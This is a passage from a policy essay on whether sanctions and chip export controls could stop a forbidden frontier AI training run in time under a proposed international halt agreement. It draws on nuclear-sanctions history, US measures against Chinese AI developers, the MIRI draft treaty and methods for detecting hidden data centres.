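| November and December 1998 | Clinton waives many of them and stops opposing international loans to Pakistan | 6 to 7 months |
| September 2001 | President George W. Bush lifts the remaining nuclear sanctions | 3 years and 4 months |

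Although neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear weapons, the United States lifted its last nuclear-test sanctions on them eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

India and Pakistan faced the full sanctions for only about two months. A government considering a forbidden training run could conclude that sanctions against it might also be short-lived. In the earlier calculation, sanctions that began at once deterred the target only if it thought they were at least 40 percent likely to last five years.

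### Countries that never started

Sanctions look weak against weapons programmes in the cases so far, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that such cases leave out the main success, which is deterrence. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible. Miller finds that since then sanctions have not stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat has deterred other countries from starting them. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

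The explanation is a selection effect like the one in the theory of threats. Countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose from sanctions, so they don't start weapons programmes. The countries that do are the isolated ones, which sanctions can hardly hurt.

Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Twelve depend on the United States and drop the idea. The other eight start, the United States sanctions all of them, and one stops. Statistics on imposed sanctions would show a success rate of one in eight, even though 13 of the 20 governments ended up without a bomb.

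The same reasoning can also overstate the effect of threats, because nobody can observe what the twelve would have done without them. If six of them would have stayed out anyway, the policy changed the outcome for seven of 14 governments. Miller tries to address this by comparing countries from 1950 to 2000. Those that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions laws existed. Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, found the case for sanctions convincing.

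The comparison leaves room for other explanations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear technology later that decade, so other barriers rose at about the same time. Countries that depended on the United States were also often its allies, and allies under American protection have less need for their own bomb.

South Korea and Taiwan, the best-documented cases, both abandoned programmes they had already begun. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) concludes that a credible threat can stop a programme under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. This matches the theory that imposed sanctions work mainly on targets that had miscalculated. But both governments relied on the United States for defence against a hostile neighbour, and they had more to fear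 from losing that protection than from losing access to American banks. A halt coalition could make a similar threat only to countries its members defend.

The threat of sanctions works only if a government also believes that it will escape punishment by holding back. Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) that the United States has damaged that belief. Iraq ended its programmes but stayed under sanctions until the invasion. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO bombing helped to overthrow its government. Iran was keeping to its nuclear deal when the United States withdrew. Drezner finds that targets now give in to threats less often than they used to. That would fit Miller's explanation, although the governments making the threats have also come to demand more.

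Applied to AI, Miller's argument suggests that a credible coalition to halt frontier training might never need to sanction most countries, because those that need its markets, chips or protection would not begin a forbidden training run. The countries left to sanction would be the few that could do without these, and sanctions against them would probably seldom work.

### How much time the weapons programmes gave

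All these sanctions had years to work. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings in 1987 and first enriched uranium in 2006. An opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, and the interim deal came more than eleven years later. The coalition could take that long because Iran needed years to build its centrifuges and stockpile, and because Iran stopped short of making a bomb. A coalition that took a tenth as long to detect, sanction and persuade an AI developer would still need over 13 months, more than three times the length of a typical frontier training run.

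The closest parallel to a training run is the final step of Iran's programme. By March 2022 Iran could have produced a bomb's worth of uranium in about a week, far too quickly for any sanctions to have an effect. Sanctions could affect only the long build-up before that, as they did when they kept carbon fibre and reactor parts out of the country. For an AI programme, the build-up is buying chips and building data centres, which can also take years. A non-member that already has enough working chips is in roughly the same position as Iran in 2022.

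Iran stayed close to a bomb for years without making one, and American intelligence agencies still believed in 2025 that it was not building a weapon. Enriching uranium to 90 percent would have revealed its intentions to inspectors and risked an attack. Once its data centre is ready, an AI developer has less reason to wait than Iran had, because training is the ordinary use of the chips and a forbidden run may look much like a permitted one from outside the building.

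## AI developers under blacklists and chip controls

The United States has restricted Chinese AI developers' access to American investors, suppliers and chips, but it has never imposed a full financial embargo on a leading one. An investment ban delayed SenseTime's share sale by about two weeks. Zhipu kept releasing stronger models after the United States put it on the Entity List. After four years of chip controls, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones.

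### SenseTime: an investment ban during a share sale

SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, planned to price its Hong Kong share offering on 10 December 2021. That day the US Treasury put it on a list of companies in which Americans may not invest, accusing it of enabling human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The ban added a financial restriction to an existing export control, because SenseTime was already on the Entity List, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. to Add SenseTime to Investment Blacklist Ahead of IPO*.

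Three days later SenseTime postponed the $768 million offering (Lau, 2021, *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*). It reopened the offering a week after that, with the same number of shares and the same price range. But it dropped the foreign companies among its cornerstone investors, who promise to buy shares before the public sale opens (Wei, 2021, *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*). The remaining cornerstone investors took $511.6 million, compared with $450 million for the original group (CGTN, 2021, *SenseTime relaunches Hong Kong IPO after U.S. investment ban*). They included at least two state-backed funds (Lung and Li, 2021, *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*).

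SenseTime's shares began trading on 30 December, 20 days after the United States announced a ban on Americans buying them. The announcement alone had delayed the listing. The executive order behind the ban gave Americans 60 days before new purchases became illegal, so SenseTime raised its money before that part of the ban applied.

SenseTime may have lost funding as well as two weeks. The company had already cut its offering from $2 billion to $767 million, according to The China Project's *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* (2021). Fear of further American measures could explain part of that cut, but so could doubts about the business. The article also says that Megvii, a Chinese rival, gave up its own Hong Kong listing after the United States put it on the Entity List, which does not forbid investment.

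The sum was also small by the standards of frontier AI. It would have bought about 25,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a quarter of the number used in the earlier example of a 90-day training run. Chinese state funds could replace foreign buyers for an offering of that size within days. They might need longer to replace tens of billions of dollars, and a poorer country might not manage it.

### Zhipu: better models after the Entity List

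Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In January 2025 the United States accused Zhipu and other organisations of helping to modernise China's military through AI research, and put them on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the listings on 15 January in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), and they took effect the next day. Zhipu immediately replied that the listing would "not materially affect" its business. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reproduced the statement.

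Zhipu had good reason to say that whether or not it was true, but its later releases support the claim. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the main ones to July 2025 (GLM-4.5), February 2026 (GLM-5), June 2026 (GLM-5.2) and August 2026 (GLM-5.3). GLM-5.3 came 19 months after the listing and is a capable model. In a controlled test reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

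The listing bars Zhipu from buying Nvidia's chips without a licence, including the weaker ones that other Chinese companies may buy. Zhipu could still use Chinese chips or rent computing from companies that already owned Nvidia chips. In January 2026 it released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. An image model needs much less computation than a frontier language model, so this does not show that Zhipu could have trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips.

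Zhipu also had little trouble raising money. Funds owned by Chinese cities invested in it within months of its being blacklisted, and in January 2026 it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. It had more trouble getting enough computing power. That same month, it limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it could not meet demand.

### Sanctions and threats in 2026

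The October 2026 sanctions on Linwei Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, and its backer, MiraclePlus, come closest to full financial sanctions on an AI developer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied Google's files between May 2022 and April 2023, and police arrested him in March 2024. The sanctions did not come until 31 months after his arrest and nine months after a jury convicted him.

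It is too early to judge the effects of these sanctions, since the period for winding down business runs until January 2027. The effects would be little guide to how sanctions would affect a frontier developer in any case. Zhisuan was a young company that hoped to copy Google's computing infrastructure. MiraclePlus invests in many start-ups, but the freeze probably reaches few of them, because seed investors usually own much less than half of a company.

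The Beijing company Moonshot AI, a more prominent developer, has so far faced only threats of sanctions. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers whose models were "stealing from our great companies", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). SiliconANGLE wrote that such sanctions would be the first to target Chinese model makers directly, overlooking earlier US measures against SenseTime and Zhipu.

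The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a technique called distillation. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation about the chips.

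Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months after these threats, and had not been sanctioned by early December. This is a poor test of whether threats work, because Bessent did not say what Moonshot could do to avoid sanctions. A halt agreement would at least specify what developers had to do.

Export measures moved slowly too. On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, along with six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm the department suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The investigation began in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records and 17 months before the listing. The interagency panel approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025,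 according to Stan, but the administration was still holding it back in June 2026.

The United States has also put pressure on one of its own leading developers. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation puts pressure on Anthropic through its customers, by pushing defence contractors to keep Claude out of their military work. Anthropic warned in court filings that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Yet its finances were strong when it filed for a stock market listing in October.

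This is weak evidence about sanctions because the government did not freeze Anthropic's money, cut off its chip supply or forbid other companies to buy from it. The legal position was also unsettled, as a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Demand for AI also grew so fast in 2026 that Anthropic could have lost billions in sales without its total revenue falling.

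### Chip controls on China since 2022

In October 2022 the United States stopped the sale to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. It has since revised the controls several times, and Chinese companies have repeatedly bought large numbers of chips shortly before stricter rules took effect.

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the rules. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s due that year. The United States banned both models two months later, so many of the chips due in 2024 probably never arrived.

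In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China. Nvidia reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Washington relaxed the rule a few months later, which shows that another weakness of such controls is that buyers can wait for them to change.

DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024, shows how much these purchases mattered. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, on 2,048 H800s. The run therefore took

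2,664,000 / 2,048 ≈ 1,300 hours ≈ 54 days.

Chip controls had barred Nvidia from selling H800s to China for about a year by the time of DeepSeek's training run. The ban could not affect the run because DeepSeek already had the chips. At $30,000 each, they would have cost only about $60 million. The slower connections between the chips made the work harder, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips compute while they exchanged data.

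Training V3 took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is small by today's standards but above the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. If a coalition had detected such a run and frozen the developer's assets on the first day, the freeze would have had less than two months to work.

Chinese developers have complained about chips more than about money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. In its late 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having less training computation than leading American models.

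The shortage continued in 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. For about three months after K3, Chinese developers released only their smaller and cheaper models, while the leading American companies released a series of flagships. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes the doubts this raised in China about whether the country's developers could keep up with less computing power and money.

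A developer that lacks the capacity to serve customers may still be able to train models, because it can move chips from serving to training if it accepts lost sales. Moonshot evidently kept enough chips for training, since it released K3.1 Pro in October.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with proprietary ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of capabilities and finds when a public proprietary model first reached it.

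Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. It had not become any worse. By this method the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so part of any figure depends on when the measurement was taken. Other measures give longer gaps:

| Source | Models and abilities compared | Gap to the proprietary frontier |
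|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private tests | 8–10 months |

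The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests. It is older than the other sources, so its figures may not describe the newest models. Developers can deliberately train for a public test, and its questions can also leak into their training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real ability. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so every figure in the table underestimates the gap between the developers themselves.

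It is hard to tell whether the gap has grown or shrunk under the controls. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by about June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, a month after that peak. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days (just over four months) behind. A single release can apparently change the estimate by half a year, so a trend based on a few models is not very reliable.

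In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, so a lag of a few months does not by itself show that chip controls are slowing a developer.

### Failure, or a delayed effect

This record could mean that the controls failed. They were meant to keep China well behind in advanced AI, but four years later its best public model matches what American companies were selling three months earlier. Zhipu reached the top of the open-weight ranking for cybersecurity while on the Entity List. DeepSeek used chips designed to comply with the rules to train a model that startled the industry.

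The other reading is that the controls work with a delay and the gap would be smaller without them. Chips last for years, so a ban on new ones hurts developers only once their old stock is small compared with everyone else's. Early loopholes, such as the H800, lengthened the delay. Kimi K3 may not be evidence about working controls, because if Kratsios is right, Moonshot trained it on chips that the controls should have blocked. Supporters of this view can point to Chinese developers' complaints and to the three months without a flagship model.

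The catch-up formula gives an idea of how large a hidden effect could be. If the controls halved the computation that a Chinese developer could use, and the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, they delayed the developer by

ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years ≈ 7.6 months.

That is longer than most of the gaps in the table, so the controls could have had a substantial effect even though the remaining gap is small. But taken literally, the result implies that without controls China's best models would now be level with or ahead of the American ones, which seems doubtful.

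The formula can also overestimate a lag. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. By the formula, China should be about 21 months behind given that sevenfold difference, or 11 months if efficiency improves ninefold a year. The measured gap is well below 21 months and mostly below 11.

Several things could explain why Chinese AI developers are only a few months behind American ones despite the chip controls. Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing abroad, and American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Trailing developers can also learn from the leaders by reading their papers, studying their products or distilling their models. A developer that copies quickly will stay a few months behind whether it has half the leader's chips or a tenth, as long as it has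 enough to copy at all. The size of the gap would then be a poor measure of how much the controls have hurt.

The share of the catching up that comes from distillation is disputed. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own changes in model design. 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot did not depend on distillation, though the company could have collected its data before then.

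The view that chip controls take effect with a delay needs a test, because its supporters could otherwise say that any gap would have been smaller without the controls. If they are right, Chinese developers should fall further behind in 2027 wherever progress depends most on computation, provided the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and rented computing. If the gap stays at a few months despite strict enforcement, the controls will look much weaker. The record so far fits both possibilities, but I give more weight to the evidence of scarcity than to the size of the gap, since several developers report the same shortage and have turned away paying customers because of it.

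Neither reading helps a coalition that has to act within months. If the controls failed, more controls of the same kind would not stop a training run. If they worked late, they took about two years to have an effect, from the first rules in October 2022 to Liang's complaint in July 2024, and DeepSeek completed its main training run for V3 after that.

A non-member may also advance more slowly after a halt than Chinese developers have, because those developers could copy the advances that others kept making at the frontier.

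## How halt proposals try to make sanctions arrive in time

Halt proposals try to gain time mainly by acting before a training run begins. Members would keep chips away from non-members, agree on penalties in advance and watch for new data centres, so that sanctions could start while a developer still had purchases to make. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the most detailed of these proposals, sets deadlines of hours or days for some steps but leaves the timing of sanctions to its members.

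### What members could do under the MIRI draft

Some restrictions would apply from the first day. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. In a post about countries that stay outside, MIRI points to a financial counterpart, a rule barring members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting or equipping banned AI research anywhere in the world. It would work like an investment ban already in force when a project began, so it would apply before anyone noticed the project.

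Further sanctions would need a decision. Article XII of the draft mainly covers forceful measures, such as sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, which it calls Protective Actions. A member should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. It may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start.

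The article does not specify how long members must wait for sanctions to work. It also lets them skip sanctions in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A four-month training run is arguably always time-sensitive, so the exception could cover the cases in which sanctions would be too slow. The article does not require anyone to impose sanctions. A member may take a Protective Action on its own, and the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, reviews it afterwards.

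A member that takes a Protective Action must publish the conditions for ending it and stop once they are met. The draft has no such rule for sanctions, although clear conditions for ending them matter at least as much. Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects only after the Security Council said it would suspend its sanctions in return.

Under Article II, members would assume that any unauthorised training above the agreement's limits aims at superintelligence, which would save them some argument about a developer's intentions. The assumption covers only training, so a coalition that wanted to punish a country for buying chips or building a data centre would still have to show the intended use of either.

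When one member accuses another, the accused member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council calls for an inspection, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. A non-member has not agreed to these rules and can ignore the complaint.

The Council itself has no deadline. It decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could protect a friendly country by withholding its consent. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 that could order an inspection by majority vote. No single government could have blocked that vote, though two governments that agree may well decide faster than 15. Neither council's decision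 would freeze any money by itself. Under the later draft, the Council can "call for sanctions", which each member would then have to impose under its own laws.

The larger problem is the chips that already exist. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular forbidden AI activity. Scher and colleagues concede that existing chips may make breakout time too short for anyone to intervene. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for a breakout. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI models, and they rely on monitoring and political will to prevent a breakout.

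### Twelve months' notice or four

A member could also leave the agreement and start training. Article XV lets it withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must transfer its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

A member that obeys this rule has almost no chips left to train on when it leaves. If it refuses, the 12 months don't protect the coalition, because the member still has its chips and can start a training run the day it gives notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons under sanctions. They suggest stronger safeguards, such as giving the United States and China switches that could permanently shut off each other's chips,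 or keeping important chips in third countries that could confiscate them. If such a switch worked, it could stop a run in minutes, and the speed of sanctions would hardly matter.

Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, which is about the fastest build time for a frontier data centre, so that members could resume training before an outsider overtook them. This would be short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements Finke compared it with.

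The recommendation assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent a non-member's growth in computing power. If no non-member had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. Members might still claim that right under international treaty law, which in rare cases lets a state leave a treaty when circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks a non-member being about to overtake the members would probably qualify.

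MIRI's 12-month rule could not serve the same purpose as Finke's clause. Suppose a non-member that already has chips builds a data centre in four months and trains for another four. A member that gave notice on the first day of construction would still be giving up its own chips when the non-member finished training.

Finke's clause limits the damage if sanctions fail, though it does not make them any faster. It could also discourage a non-member, which would know that its lead might not last. But members might use the clause too readily. MIRI warns that countries with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain that an outside project can be stopped. A few months of sanctions with no visible effect could create that uncertainty.

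### Penalties that middle powers agree on in advance

The United States and China may not want a halt, so one proposal would have middle powers form a coalition without them to pressure both. Its members would set red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose them together, which would make them predictable and spread any retaliation across the coalition. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population.

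Agreeing on the penalties beforehand would remove much of the delay in reaching a decision. But if the coalition had only just reached the threshold, the target could still trade with up to 80 percent of the world economy. The coalition would also lack the strongest financial sanction, since only the United States can close a foreign bank's dollar accounts.

Middle powers have more control over goods. MIRI notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, that TSMC makes almost all AI processors, and that two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could seriously restrict the supply of new chips, but it would have much less effect on the millions of chips that American companies already own.

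The proposal's designers admit that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. A critic argued that leaders in Washington or Beijing who expected superintelligence in two to five years would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. One of the designers called this argument reasonable and said it was why the proposal also recognises a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The designer added that the economic measures might at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers prepared other ways to deter them.

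The critic also warned that the United States could pressure members one at a time until some left. The designer accepted this too. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but the coalition would need governments deeply convinced of the danger. This second concession seems more damaging for timing, because automatic penalties are fast only if members keep their promise to impose them, and a threat from Washington would give each member a reason to hesitate.

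### How soon a coalition could notice a project

No penalty can start until someone notices the project. Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that satellites and other methods can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues agree, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. On the draft's assumptions, a thousand H100s could exceed its training limit in about 12 days. This is shorter than the earlier estimate of a month because the draft assumes faster, less precise arithmetic. A coalition might therefore never detect a small violation.

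Public information shows who owns chips much better than where the chips are. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI had identified the facilities that held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the companies that owned 78 percent. An asset freeze may need only the owner's name. Intelligence agencies can see more than Epoch AI can, but the MIRI draft encourages members to watch non-members without requiring it.

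Satellites can spot a data centre during construction, many months before training starts, but they usually cannot show what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and may not even distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings. Infrared images can help, because constant use and cooling may keep the building within a narrow range of temperatures, but only once the chips are running, when most of the time available for sanctions has passed.

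Suppliers' records could help establish earlier whether a suspected site is a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the companies that sell them may know about a hidden site. A large order for liquid cooling, together with a new building and a new power line, would be much better evidence than the building alone.

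Construction is also the best time to catch a government that is trying hard to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centers on the seabed, where heat would rarely reveal them. It recommends watching the ships that lay power cables and the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels. No single method would be enough, but each would make concealment harder.

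Strict control of new chips would make the search for hidden capacity easier. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if no new chips could reach unmonitored buyers, a coalition would have to search only once, when the agreement began. Chip smuggling into China suggests this control would be hard to achieve.

### Which delays the remedies could shorten

Automatic penalties would shorten the time needed to decide on sanctions. The restored UN sanctions on Iran offer a model, because no veto could block their return. A halt agreement could use the same rule, with sanctions starting 30 days after a member reports a forbidden project unless the Security Council votes to stop them.

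Someone would still have to report the violation. Britain, France and Germany waited more than six years to do so after Iran first broke the limits in its nuclear deal. A fully automatic rule would start the countdown to sanctions when inspectors or an independent technical body reported a violation, so no government would have to decide when to begin. Governments could still undo the sanctions later. The United States began easing its automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan after two months.

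Preparing secondary sanctions in advance would shorten the delay before they impose costs. Officials could draft the legal orders and tell banks in neutral countries what they would lose by handling payments for a forbidden project. European banks cut off Russian banks within days in 2022, so a well-prepared cut-off could be very fast. The coalition would also have to omit the three-month wind-down period that the United States allowed in the Ding case.

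Preparing sanctions in advance also gives the target time to protect itself. A coalition could reduce this problem by publishing the rule and keeping the targets' names secret, though a government planning a forbidden run will know the rule applies to it.

Gathering chips under supervision would help more than speeding up sanctions, because it would lengthen the time a developer needs. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared and monitored sites. If a member later broke the agreement, others would know where its chips were and could disable them. The member would then have to buy or make new ones, which sanctions and export controls could hinder for years.

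None of this applies to a country that never joins. MIRI therefore calls it vital to bring in the countries that already have large numbers of chips, using sanctions if inducements fail, and expects most of them to depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. This may be the most promising use of financial pressure, because a campaign to make a country join has no fixed deadline. It could take a year or two and still succeed, as long as the country did not start a forbidden training run in the meantime. But the campaign could also provoke such a run, if the country decided to train while it still had its chips.

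A threat of lasting penalties could avoid all three delays, provided the coalition promised to lift sanctions quickly if the developer stopped and to keep them for years if it finished. Sanctions for a finished run need a fixed term because nobody could verify that the developer had deleted every copy of the model, so a coalition that demanded deletion would never know when to lift them. The coalition could announce, for example, that if a developer completes a run, the country will lose access to members' banks for five years.

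Members could make the threat more believable by writing the five years into law. The law would have to let officials grant relief when a training run stops early, or the target would gain nothing by stopping. A future legislature could still change or repeal it.

### One project with and without the remedies

A non-member that builds a gigawatt data centre in 12 months and then trains for four would finish in 16 months. The 12 months match the fastest planned site of that size, and the four months are a typical estimate for a frontier run. The other figures in this example are assumptions. The developer orders its chips from abroad and receives them between months nine and 12.

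Without the remedies, the coalition objects only to training. It notices the run a month after training begins, takes two months to agree on sanctions and allows three months to wind down existing business. With the remedies, the coalition treats an unexplained large data centre as grounds for sanctions. It identifies the site after three months, sanctions start automatically a month later, and foreign banks take another month to stop payments. The last column applies the same automatic sanctions to a developer that already has a working data centre, and assumes the coalition notices the run after one month.

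| | New site, without remedies | New site, with remedies | Existing site, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition notices the project | Month 13 | Month 3 | Month 1 |
| Sanctions begin | Month 15 | Month 4 | Month 2 |
| Foreign payments stop | Month 18 | Month 5 | Month 3 |
| Chips arrive | Months 9–12 | Due in months 9–12 | Already installed |
| Training ends | Month 16 | Month 16, unless stopped | Month 4, unless stopped |
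| Time left to make the target give way | 1 month | 12 months | 2 months |
| Chance that it gives way in time | 1 percent | 14 percent | 2 percent |

The last row assumes that sanctions succeed within a year 14 percent of the time, as they have in the past, and that those successes are spread evenly over the year. This very rough estimate suggests that faster sanctions alone would rarely change a determined government's mind.

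Denial improves much more. Without the remedies, *D* + *C* is 15 + 3 = 18 months, two months after training ends. With them, it is 4 + 1 = 5 months, four months before the first chips are due in month nine. The developer will then have no chips for its data centre unless it finds another way to pay or another seller.

That result depends on what the developer buys first. In Finke's scenario, the non-member has its chips before it starts to build. Sanctions in month four could then interrupt only deliveries of the remaining equipment and the work of the foreign engineers who install it. This might still delay the project, as the loss of foreign engineers did at Fujian Jinhua, but a developer that prepared well could avoid most of the damage.

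The plan would also fail if the developer built the site in only four months, as xAI did in Memphis, because the site would open just as the sanctions began. The coalition would have to act on the chip orders instead, before any construction was visible.

The remedies achieve little against the developer with an existing site. Payments stop with a month of training left, but the developer has nothing essential to buy in that month. By the same calculation, the chance that it gives way would rise to only about 5 percent if the delay were cut from two months to one day. Against such a developer, the coalition would have to rely on the threat it made before the run started.

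### The risk of punishing the wrong country

Sanctions that begin earlier will rest on weaker evidence. Most large data centres have lawful uses, and a country may have good commercial or military reasons to keep one secret. The following example uses invented numbers to show how quickly mistakes could accumulate.

Suppose non-members are building 100 large data centres, five of them for forbidden training. Satellite analysts correctly flag 90 percent of the five, but they also flag 20 percent of the other 95. They would flag on average 4.5 forbidden projects and 19 innocent ones, so only

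4.5 / (4.5 + 19) ≈ 19 percent

of the flagged sites would deserve sanctions. Now suppose the coalition checks suppliers' records before it acts, and that this second test catches 90 percent of the remaining forbidden projects and wrongly implicates 5 percent of the innocent ones. About four forbidden projects and one innocent one would be left, and the share would rise to

4.05 / (4.05 + 0.95) ≈ 81 percent.

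The second check might take a few weeks. The coalition would have time for it in month three of a 16-month project, but not in month three of a four-month run. The check would help less if both tests tended to make the same mistakes, such as confusing AI with weather forecasting or other scientific computing.

Mistakes would also weaken the threat, because a wrongly accused government might decide that it might as well train the forbidden model. A coalition could limit the harm by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. It might hold up shipments of chips and cooling equipment until the country admitted inspectors, and freeze assets only if the country refused. Refusal would be weak evidence of a violation, since governments often keep foreign inspectors out of sites that have nothing to do with the dispute.

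### Whether it is enough to slow a project down

Supporters can reply that sanctions only have to slow a project while other measures take effect, such as negotiations, tighter chip controls or, as a last resort, the forceful steps in Article XII. The middle-power proposal's designer made this argument, and past cases give it some support. Sanctions and export controls seem to have delayed Iran's Arak reactor by years and Russia's missile production by about six months.

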